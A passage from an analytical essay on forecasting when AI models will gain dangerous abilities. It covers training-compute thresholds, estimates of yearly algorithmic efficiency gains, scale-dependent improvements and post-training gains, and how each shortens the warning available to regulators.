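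Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, argues that the word "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, and had earlier guessed the same for the Opus 4 models, several of which now look likely to fall under the ceiling. That would make the earlier guess at least three times too high for those models, which fits McCandlish's complaint, although part of the gap may come from how people count operations. Many chips perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same hardware running for the same time can produce two different FLOP totals.

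Nesov also suspects that Anthropic trained one of the Opus models partly on the outputs of a larger model. If so, counting only the smaller model's training compute leaves out compute that contributed to its abilities. An outsider would need to know how a developer counts such compute before comparing its figures with another developer's.

Anthropic could have trained a far larger model than most of those it released, even allowing for the chips that serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI thinks the company probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, a million H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. The limits on chips and construction therefore restrict the industry's total computing over several years but barely limit the size of one laboratory's next run.

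This creates a problem for any forecast stated in raw compute. Suppose forecasters use Grok 4 as their baseline and predict a dangerous ability at four times its compute, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A regulator plans to act when a developer starts a run of that size. If a developer reaches the ability with 10²⁶ FLOP and better methods, the run meant to trigger the response never happens. The warning-time formula also fails when training compute stops growing, because g is then 1 and ln(g) is zero, so it gives no arrival date however quickly the models are improving.

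Laws that apply above a fixed amount of compute have the same weakness. McCandlish said that Anthropic treated 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers because the higher threshold could exclude capable models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since the company believes it trains more efficiently.

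Raw compute still matters. McCandlish calls it an important foundation for AI research, and Nesov estimates that even with the better methods that became available in 2026, training a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. But forecasters have to take their baseline from the developer whose next model they want to predict. Four times the compute of Grok 4 is a different amount from four times the compute of a Claude model, and there is no reason to expect models trained with those amounts to have the same abilities.

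### Training runs come in steps

The growth rate describes a smooth line, but developers train a limited number of large models, so compute rises in jumps. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 used about 106 times the compute of GPT-1, and GPT-3 used 163 times that of GPT-2. The record for training compute across all developers has risen more gradually, as these estimates for successive record holders show.

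| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| FLAN 137B | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10 |

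Three of the six steps were larger than fourfold. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they did, the last step splits into a 6-fold step and a 1.7-fold step, and three of the seven steps were larger than fourfold. A record set by another developer is also a poor substitute for an intermediate model from the same developer, because a change of training data alone can move the emergence point, as Snell and colleagues found.

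Suppose a laboratory trains one large model a year, each with five times the compute of the last, and forecasters can predict abilities that emerge at up to four times the current model's compute. They can then predict an ability that emerges at three times that compute. If compute grew smoothly, the ability would arrive after 8.2 months, but the laboratory trains no model of that size, so it arrives with the next model, after twelve months. This gives the regulator almost four more months. However, the next model is well past the point at which the ability emerges and may perform the task much better than chance.

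If a laboratory increases training compute fivefold in a single step, an ability that emerges at four and a half times the compute arrives with the new model, and the forecast misses it. With smaller steps, the forecasters could have refitted their curve to a model at twice the compute and seen the ability coming.

How often a forecast misses an ability that the next model gains depends on the size of the step in compute and how far ahead the forecast reaches. Under the simplifying assumption that such an ability is equally likely to emerge at any point between the two models on a logarithmic scale of compute, a forecast that reaches to four times the current model's compute would miss about 14% of the abilities gained in a fivefold step and a third of those gained in an eightfold step like the one to GPT-4. A forecast that reaches to only 1.9 times the current compute, as the method of Snell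 and colleagues did on CommonsenseQA, would miss 60% even in the fivefold step.

The developer can recover some of the lost warning by training smaller models with the new recipe before the main run and by testing checkpoints during it. If a six-month run uses compute at a steady rate and ends at five times the previous compute, it reaches four times that level after about 4.8 months, so a test at that point would leave roughly five weeks before training ends. Outsiders get this warning only if the developer shares it.

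Steps in training compute may also shrink if developers keep extending the pretraining of an existing model, as Nesov believes both OpenAI and Anthropic now do. Each extended version would give forecasters another data point to fit. But Nesov also expects Anthropic's next large run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If that guess and the one for Fable 5.0 are both right, the run will use five times as much compute as Fable 5.0.

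## Better algorithms and data

Anthropic's recent models could set records with less than 10²⁶ FLOP because a unit of training compute now yields more capability than it used to. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 1.6 times to about 60 times. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could come to accelerate itself. Uncertainty about the yearly efficiency gain affected the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

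Limited data explains some of the disagreement. The rest exists because researchers have measured different things under the same name, which a forecaster can correct for.

### How researchers measure efficiency

The most intuitive method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher measured capability by average score on ten benchmarks and set a threshold every five points. For each threshold, Scher kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the rate at which the required compute falls each year.

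The slopes ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times a year. Their median was 16, and an average that gave more weight to thresholds with more models was 57, rounded up to 60 in the title. Slopes as high as 30,000 can appear because each line is fitted to only a handful of models. In an extreme case from an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

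One critic suspected that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models reputed to make up for weak algorithms with a lot of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. Scher's overall estimate is more cautious than the title, at 20 times a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Other researchers fit a statistical model to capability, compute and time together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score S and related it to training compute C:

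S = k · ln(C) + q

k is the gain in capability from more compute, and q is the quality of the algorithms and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k). To estimate k, the researchers needed models that shared a training recipe but differed in compute. They had enough data on only three families, with four models in each: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models of their day, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

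The estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a gain of 4 times a year, while using only the LLaMA 3.1 models gives 20. The LLaMA 3.1 models improved less with extra compute, so algorithms have to account for more of the overall progress. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family differs and trust it less than the others, but they had no strong reason to drop it.

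Most later work starts from a 2024 estimate based on language models from 2012 to 2023. It put the gain at about 2.8 times a year, which halves the compute needed for a given result every eight months. The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of task a model can complete and estimated a gain of about 3 times a year.

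Researchers can also rerun old and new methods side by side, which avoids guessing how much compute a laboratory used. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest began in 2024 with a model in the style of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and contestants have since cut the compute by a factor of roughly 30. Gundlach spreads this gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives 1.6 times a year. Spreading it over the contest's two years would give more than fivefold a year, but would credit the contestants with ideas that other people had published since 2019.

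Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, 2026) trained small models from scratch using public recipes and datasets from successive years. Moving from the 2019 recipe and dataset to the 2025 ones cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | 2012–2023 | Statistical model, pretraining only | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
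| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute at fixed capability | 16× or 57× | 2–200× around an overall 20× |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Reruns with the same data and model size | 1.6× | not given |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Reruns of old and new recipes and data | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

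In February 2026 Anson Ho, who had worked on two of these estimates, reviewed the evidence in the Epoch AI essay and estimated progress at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho warns that it is a guess and might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates disagree

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Forecasters usually want to know how much algorithmic improvements help the leading developers reach a capability that nobody has yet. Catching up is easier because developers know that the capability is achievable, sometimes know how the leader achieved it, and can train smaller models on the stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of such distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% of the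 compute.

Distillation of this kind reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without producing a new one. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can distil the resulting model into a copy that needs less compute, but this doesn't improve the best model that 10²⁵ FLOP can produce. The usual accounting also leaves out the compute that went into the teacher, so the saving looks larger than it was. For these reasons, Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. Scher considers this unprincipled for measuring catch-up, since developers who are catching up will use whatever models they can get. Both choices seem right for the questions these researchers were asking.

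Still, the catch-up rate probably isn't just an effect of unusual models. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one outperformed the older with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of roughly 40 a year, although the newer model uses far more computation on each answer. Even the critic who disputed Scher's method expected the compute needed to match one leading open model to fall by a factor of about 13 within a year.

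Researchers also disagree about the contribution of better data. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data, though there were signs that new algorithms had begun to contribute more. The experiment by Patel and Han supports this for small models. They paired recipes from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025) with public datasets from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a single dataset isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different text. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

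Those two factors multiply to 44, but the yearly rate of 1.57 implies a combined saving of only about 15 times from 2019 to 2025, so the gains overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same overlap among changes to the model alone. Individual improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 gave only 7.9 when combined. Multiplying separately measured improvements to get a yearly rate will therefore probably give too high a figure.

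The importance of data also depends on the test. The NanoGPT contest fixes the dataset, so its rate of 1.6 times a year includes no progress from data. Gundlach estimates that including data would raise the rate to about 2.2, but attributes much of the difference to how developers use data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and could have done much better with a larger dataset of the same quality. Gundlach finds it more plausible that data explains most progress on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where training text close to the subject helps a lot.

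Patel and Han doubt that their split holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one can train on mediocre text and still benefit from the quantity. They also point out that many recipe improvements keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that experiments on small models don't measure.

Laboratories also differ in the quality of their software. Parker Whitfill has criticised the 2024 estimate because its statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the model will attribute to compute some of the progress that came from the methods, and its estimate of the efficiency rate will be too low. If laboratories with poor methods compensate with very large runs, the estimate will be too high. According to the Epoch AI essay,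 the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The later model, by Ho and colleagues, reduces the problem by estimating the effect of compute within individual model families, but it depends on just twelve models.

Some laboratories' efficiency figures may include gains that compute estimates already count. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, objects that this rate would multiply efficiency by about 16,000 over seven years, and suspects that some of the claimed improvement should be counted as compute. Suppose a company buys more chips, its use of them drops from 60% of peak speed to 40% because a larger number is harder to connect, and its engineers get it back to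 60%. The engineers may call that an efficiency gain of 1.5 times, but an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips and assumes a steady 60% has already included that gain.

Byrnes thinks core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the move to today's basic model design and one correction to how developers scale it. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents this as a rough reading of other people's evidence. The estimate is closer to the results of the rerun experiments than to Amodei's guess.

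### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the improvement in efficiency may depend on compute, whereas all the rates so far describe it as improving with time. To explain the 2024 estimate, which implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, they trained a small modern model and then replaced its components one at a time with older versions. Most of the changes altered efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the improvements together came to less than a factor of ten.

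Comparing whole designs at different sizes revealed the missing gains. Modern language models are Transformers, a design that replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network) after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If both designs' loss curves continue in the same way, the switch to the early Transformer gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

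The other large gain came from correcting an influential 2020 scaling law, which had led developers to spend too much of their extra compute on larger models and too little on more data. The error made almost no difference in small runs, but by 2023 fixing it gave a 3.7-fold gain. All the improvements whose benefit stays constant as compute grows contributed another factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefit grows with compute account for 88% of that total.

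An algorithm becomes more valuable with scale if its loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose that, after subtracting the floor that neither can go below, an old design's loss falls as C⁻ᵇ¹ and a new design's as C⁻ᵇ², with b₂ larger than b₁. To match a new-design run of size C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(b₂/b₁). The gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain = constant · Cˢ, where s = b₂/b₁ − 1

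If developers increase compute by a factor of g every year, the measured gain grows by a factor of gˢ a year even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and find that a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, which implies that s is about 0.35.

A forecaster who attributes the 63% to the passage of time will misestimate growth in effective compute as soon as compute growth changes. The table compares that forecaster's estimate with the correct one, under the assumption that the whole gain depends on scale. The figures are calculated from the two published rates.

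| Yearly growth in training compute | Effective compute if efficiency always grows 1.63× | Effective compute if the gain depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 8× | 13.0× | 16.4× |
| 4.1× | 6.7× | 6.7× |
| 2× | 3.3× | 2.5× |
| none | 1.63× | no growth |

The two methods agree only when compute grows at the same rate as when the efficiency gain was measured. If compute stops growing, a forecaster who multiplies the rates still expects steady progress, but in this example there is none.

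The measured rate of progress depends just as much on the reference model. The same sequence of models improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. That advantage comes from mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of the model for each token. A capability forecast fitted to Transformers already includes their gains from scale, because the fitted curve shows how they perform with more compute. Multiplying the forecast's compute growth by 1.63 would count those gains twice.

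The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated four orders of magnitude beyond them and are sensitive to the exact slope of the LSTM curve. The researchers didn't test datasets, and their account stops in 2023. They also don't explain the factor of 6.5 between their total and the 2024 estimate.

On the other hand, they may have understated how much the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. They credited mixture of experts with a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers in which its advantage keeps growing with compute. The advantage is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

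In Whitfill and colleagues' model, investment in compute also contributes to the discovery of better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress even if every algorithm were equally useful at every scale.

### Progress without much larger runs

AI progress did not slow when training runs stopped getting much larger, which suggests that scale is not its only major cause. The Epoch AI essay notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used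 modest compute also suggests that progress depends on more than scale.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the scale argument, in which efficiency stops improving whenever compute stops growing, but weaker evidence against scale dependence in general. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new algorithms useful, and that researchers then take time to find them. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, for example, seems to work badly on small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it. The gains of 2025 could therefore have depended on compute that developers had already added, in which case gains would shrink as researchers ran out of algorithms to find at that scale. Measurements of how the benefits of reinforcement learning change with scale are not good enough to settle this.

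Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many algorithmic gains grow with compute but thinks this barely distorts the figures laboratories use internally. The distortion is large when researchers compare today's models with a design that is many years old and used many orders of magnitude less compute, but Davidson guesses that a laboratory compares its new model with its own methods from about a year earlier.

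Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3 times. Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove that part, the company trains a model with its 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that its 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5 times at constant compute.

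In this example, holding compute constant lowers the rate, but not to zero. Outsiders don't know how large the correction is in practice, because they haven't seen the laboratories' curves, and Davidson is guessing at how the laboratories measure. A laboratory would need only to train its new recipe once at last year's scale and publish both numbers. Forecasters would then know how much of its progress would continue if compute growth slowed. Davidson asks companies to publish this kind of data.

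### Choosing a rate for a forecast

A forecaster needs a rate measured at the frontier to predict when the leading developers will reach a capability that no model has yet. The sixfold figure from Ho and colleagues comes closest, but it should be quoted with its range of 1 to 50. The tenfold guess in the Epoch AI essay is more recent and also covers post-training, so a forecaster who uses it shouldn't add the gains from reinforcement learning again. The small reruns, which gave about 1.6 times a year, are the most carefully controlled measurements, but they are better treated as a low case because they leave out post-training and most of the benefits of scale.

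The catch-up rate suits forecasts about developers behind the frontier, such as when a smaller company or an open-weight developer will match an existing model. It also shows how quickly a fixed legal threshold can lose its effect. At Scher's overall rate of 20 times a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. That is below both the threshold in California's SB 53 and the lower one that Anthropic now recommends.

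These rates all describe periods when compute was growing quickly. A forecaster who expects that growth to slow should lower the efficiency rate too, though probably not to 1, given what happened in 2025. For a single laboratory, its own year-on-year comparison at constant compute would be better than any industry average, because laboratories' methods differ so much.

Applying a yearly rate of improvement cannot fully update a forecast fitted to models with older data or an older architecture, because new data can also move the emergence point, as it did between the two versions of OpenLLaMA. The forecaster still has to refit the curve to small models built with the new data or architecture.

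Those small models need to cover a range of sizes, because a test at a single size can't show whether a new design's advantage grows with scale. Suppose the new design needs half the compute of the old one in a small test. If its advantage is constant, it will also need half the compute in a run a thousand times larger. If its advantage grows as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, it will need about 1/22 of the compute in that larger run.

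## Gains made after pretraining

Post-training can shorten the warning time by improving an existing model, while a new algorithm or a better dataset usually has no effect until a developer uses it to pretrain a new one. Suppose forecasters predict that an ability will emerge at four times the compute of the largest existing model, and a regulator expects that to take about ten months. Six weeks later, the developer puts that model through a new round of reinforcement learning, and it passes a test for the ability. Its pretraining loss hasn't changed and its total training compute may have grown by only a few per cent, so the regulator would not have foreseen this by tracking either number.

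The forecasters may still have been right about the models they measured, which had the old post-training. To find out how much a new technique shortens the forecast horizon, they have to express its benefit in the same unit as the forecast.

### Measuring a gain in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such benefits as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have improved performance as much as a given technique does. Take a model trained with compute C, apply the technique and record the score. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach that score:

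compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning added about 0.1%. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, it outperformed GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than 20 times as much. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model with only seven times its compute, and in translation it didn't improve significantly even though it had a translation tool. Measured as a ratio of training compute, the gain therefore ranged from 1 (no benefit) to more than 20, depending on the task.

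The definition assumes that developers trained both models as efficiently as possible, which they rarely did. GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, so a better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less compute.

When no existing model matches the improved one, the researchers interpolate. For example, a new way of training a verifier (a second model that rates candidate solutions) raised the score on a maths test by 8 percentage points. With the old verifier, a model with about 200 times more pretraining compute scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. For one combination of techniques on a hard maths test, the same method gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times the compute, which the researchers called implausible. A very large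 gain can simply mean that extra pretraining does little to raise scores on that test.

### What the 2023 review found

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with the extra training it requires and the extra computation it uses per answer.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
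| Tools | Toolformer | 1 to more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | about 9 or more on several tests | none | up to 10× |
| Scaffolding (programs that direct the model's work) | LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action | more than 10 on HumanEval | none | about 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200× |
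| Better fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science tests, more than 67 on maths | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the post-training techniques surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a 20-fold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

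Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from results in other people's papers rather than from their own experiments. Most of the results came from the papers that introduced the techniques, and inventors may choose tests on which their technique does well. The researchers have little confidence in any single figure but think the figures are informative taken together. When they repeated the calculation for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gains were smaller.

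A forecaster also cannot multiply the gains together. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one after another, to a billion-parameter version of the 2022 programming system. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but fell at three of the six steps. A smaller model with all six techniques beat the billion-parameter model with none, which puts the combined gain at a factor of a little over 6.

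The review is now mainly of historical interest. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use have long been standard, so current models, and the forecasts fitted to them, already include much of the benefit. The low training cost also no longer holds for the most important recent technique, large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic rewards), according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the loss figures Anthropic published in December.

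### Similar loss, different ability

Those figures show how important post-training has become. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss and by their score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 reports the values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
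| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Only models from the same developer can be compared here. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, and Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings but OpenAI's models at publicly available settings.

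Scores rose by 10.5 points across the three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025, with no visible change in loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and 12 points more than GPT-4.5, whose loss was clearly lower. A regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by loss would have worried about GPT-4.5 but not o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

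Kaplan did not convert these differences into compute, but a rough conversion is possible. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points more. Let X be the unpublished ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, o3's gain is equivalent to multiplying GPT-4o's training compute by X^2.2. Even if GPT-4.5 used only twice as much compute as GPT-4o, that multiplier is about 4.6, enough to use up a fourfold horizon. If it used ten times as much, the multiplier is about 160. Some of GPT-4.5's 10 points probably came from newer data and post-training, in which case the true multiplier is larger. But this estimate compares only three models on an average of many tests, and the gain on any one dangerous ability could be very different.

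In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Pachocki argues instead that other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. Both can be right, because even if reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model (the model after pretraining) has already learned, an ability nobody could bring out before becomes available only when someone finds a way to do so.

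A limit on pretraining could make forecasts based on pretraining even less informative, just as regulators came to rely on them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects laboratories under such a limit to turn to smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, and thinks they might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

### Jumps and rates

A jump is a technique that arrives once and improves every model by a fixed factor. A jump with a compute-equivalent gain of M reduces a forecast's compute multiple from N to N/M. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a twofold gain reduces a fourfold multiple to twofold and cuts the warning from 10.3 months to 5.2. A fourfold gain leaves no warning. A fivefold gain reduces the multiple to 0.8, so the existing model has the ability once the developer applies the technique.

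The date of the jump matters too. Halfway through a year, compute has grown by a factor of about 2.2, so an ability forecast at four times the starting compute needs a further factor of about 1.8. A technique that arrives then and is worth more than that makes the ability available immediately, whether it is worth two times the compute or twenty. If a large jump is coming, the warning lasts until the jump, and a scaling law does not predict when that will be.

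Developers also improve post-training steadily, by adding training tasks and refining rewards. A steady improvement belongs in the growth factor. If post-training adds a factor of p a year, the formula becomes

warning time in years = ln(N) / (ln(g) + ln(p))

With g = 5 and p = 2, a fourfold forecast gives 7.2 months of warning. The two treatments diverge over longer horizons because a single twofold jump always shortens the warning by 5.2 months, while a rate of 2 shortens it by 30%, however long it is.

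The arrival of reasoning models seems to have brought both a jump in capability and faster improvement afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well on individual measures. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer, so the researchers could not separate the effects of these changes.

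All three measures lean towards maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no change in pace. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it may have missed a change. Even so, a forecaster should hesitate to apply a rate measured on maths problems to laboratory work in biology, for example.

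Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to isolate the continuing rate of gains made after pretraining. Ivanov measured the base-model loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, then fitted the models' ECI scores to that loss and to release date. At the same base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) would have remained if base models had stopped improving.

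If a forecaster ignored gains made after pretraining and measured everything else correctly, the estimated warning would be about twice as long as the real one, or between 1.5 and 4 times as long across Ivanov's interval. This calculation assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models, whose base-model losses outsiders mostly can't measure.

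### Counting the same gain twice

A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by an efficiency rate and then by a post-training rate may count some gains twice. The sixfold efficiency estimate from Ho and colleagues rests on benchmark scores that come mostly from models that had already been post-trained. When reinforcement learning raises a model's score but hardly changes its training compute, the estimate includes that gain as an improvement in algorithms.

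If the sixfold annual rate already includes a twofold gain from post-training, better pretraining contributes the remaining factor of three. A forecaster who multiplies six by two counts the post-training gain twice and gets twelvefold growth a year instead of sixfold.

Whether a forecaster should add a separate rate for post-training gains depends on how the researchers measured efficiency. A forecaster can add one to the 2024 estimate and to the small reruns by Gundlach and by Patel and Han, since none of them includes post-training. Scher's catch-up rates and the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues are based on what finished models can do, so they already include these gains. Adding another rate to them or to Ho's tenfold guess would be a mistake, except to account for techniques that came after the data ended.

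A jump can also inflate the growth rate used in a forecast. If a fivefold jump falls within a two-year measurement period, it raises the average yearly rate by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A forecaster who projects that rate forward assumes that an advance as important as the first reasoning models will occur every two years. That may happen, but the assumption needs its own evidence. Using the inflated rate and also dividing the horizon by five counts the jump twice.

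With Ivanov's approach, a forecaster can use falling loss to measure progress in pretraining and the trend at fixed loss to measure the remaining progress. The two measures overlap very little.

### Post-training the test models

Forecasters can avoid some of these corrections by giving their test models the post-training they expect the future model to receive. If they put five small models through the same reinforcement learning, fit a curve to the results and extend it, the forecast already includes that technique and they don't need to subtract anything for it. This works if the technique helps large models about as much as the curve implies, and if the developer doesn't find a better technique.

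Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores developers reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mainly tests knowledge, base models scored close to the best post-trained models, but they scored far lower on competition maths and on following instructions. Forecasters therefore need to account for post-training when predicting how well models will reason, but can nearly ignore it when predicting what models will know. Base models' scores also fell more often as compute grew, while the best post-trained scores rose more consistently.

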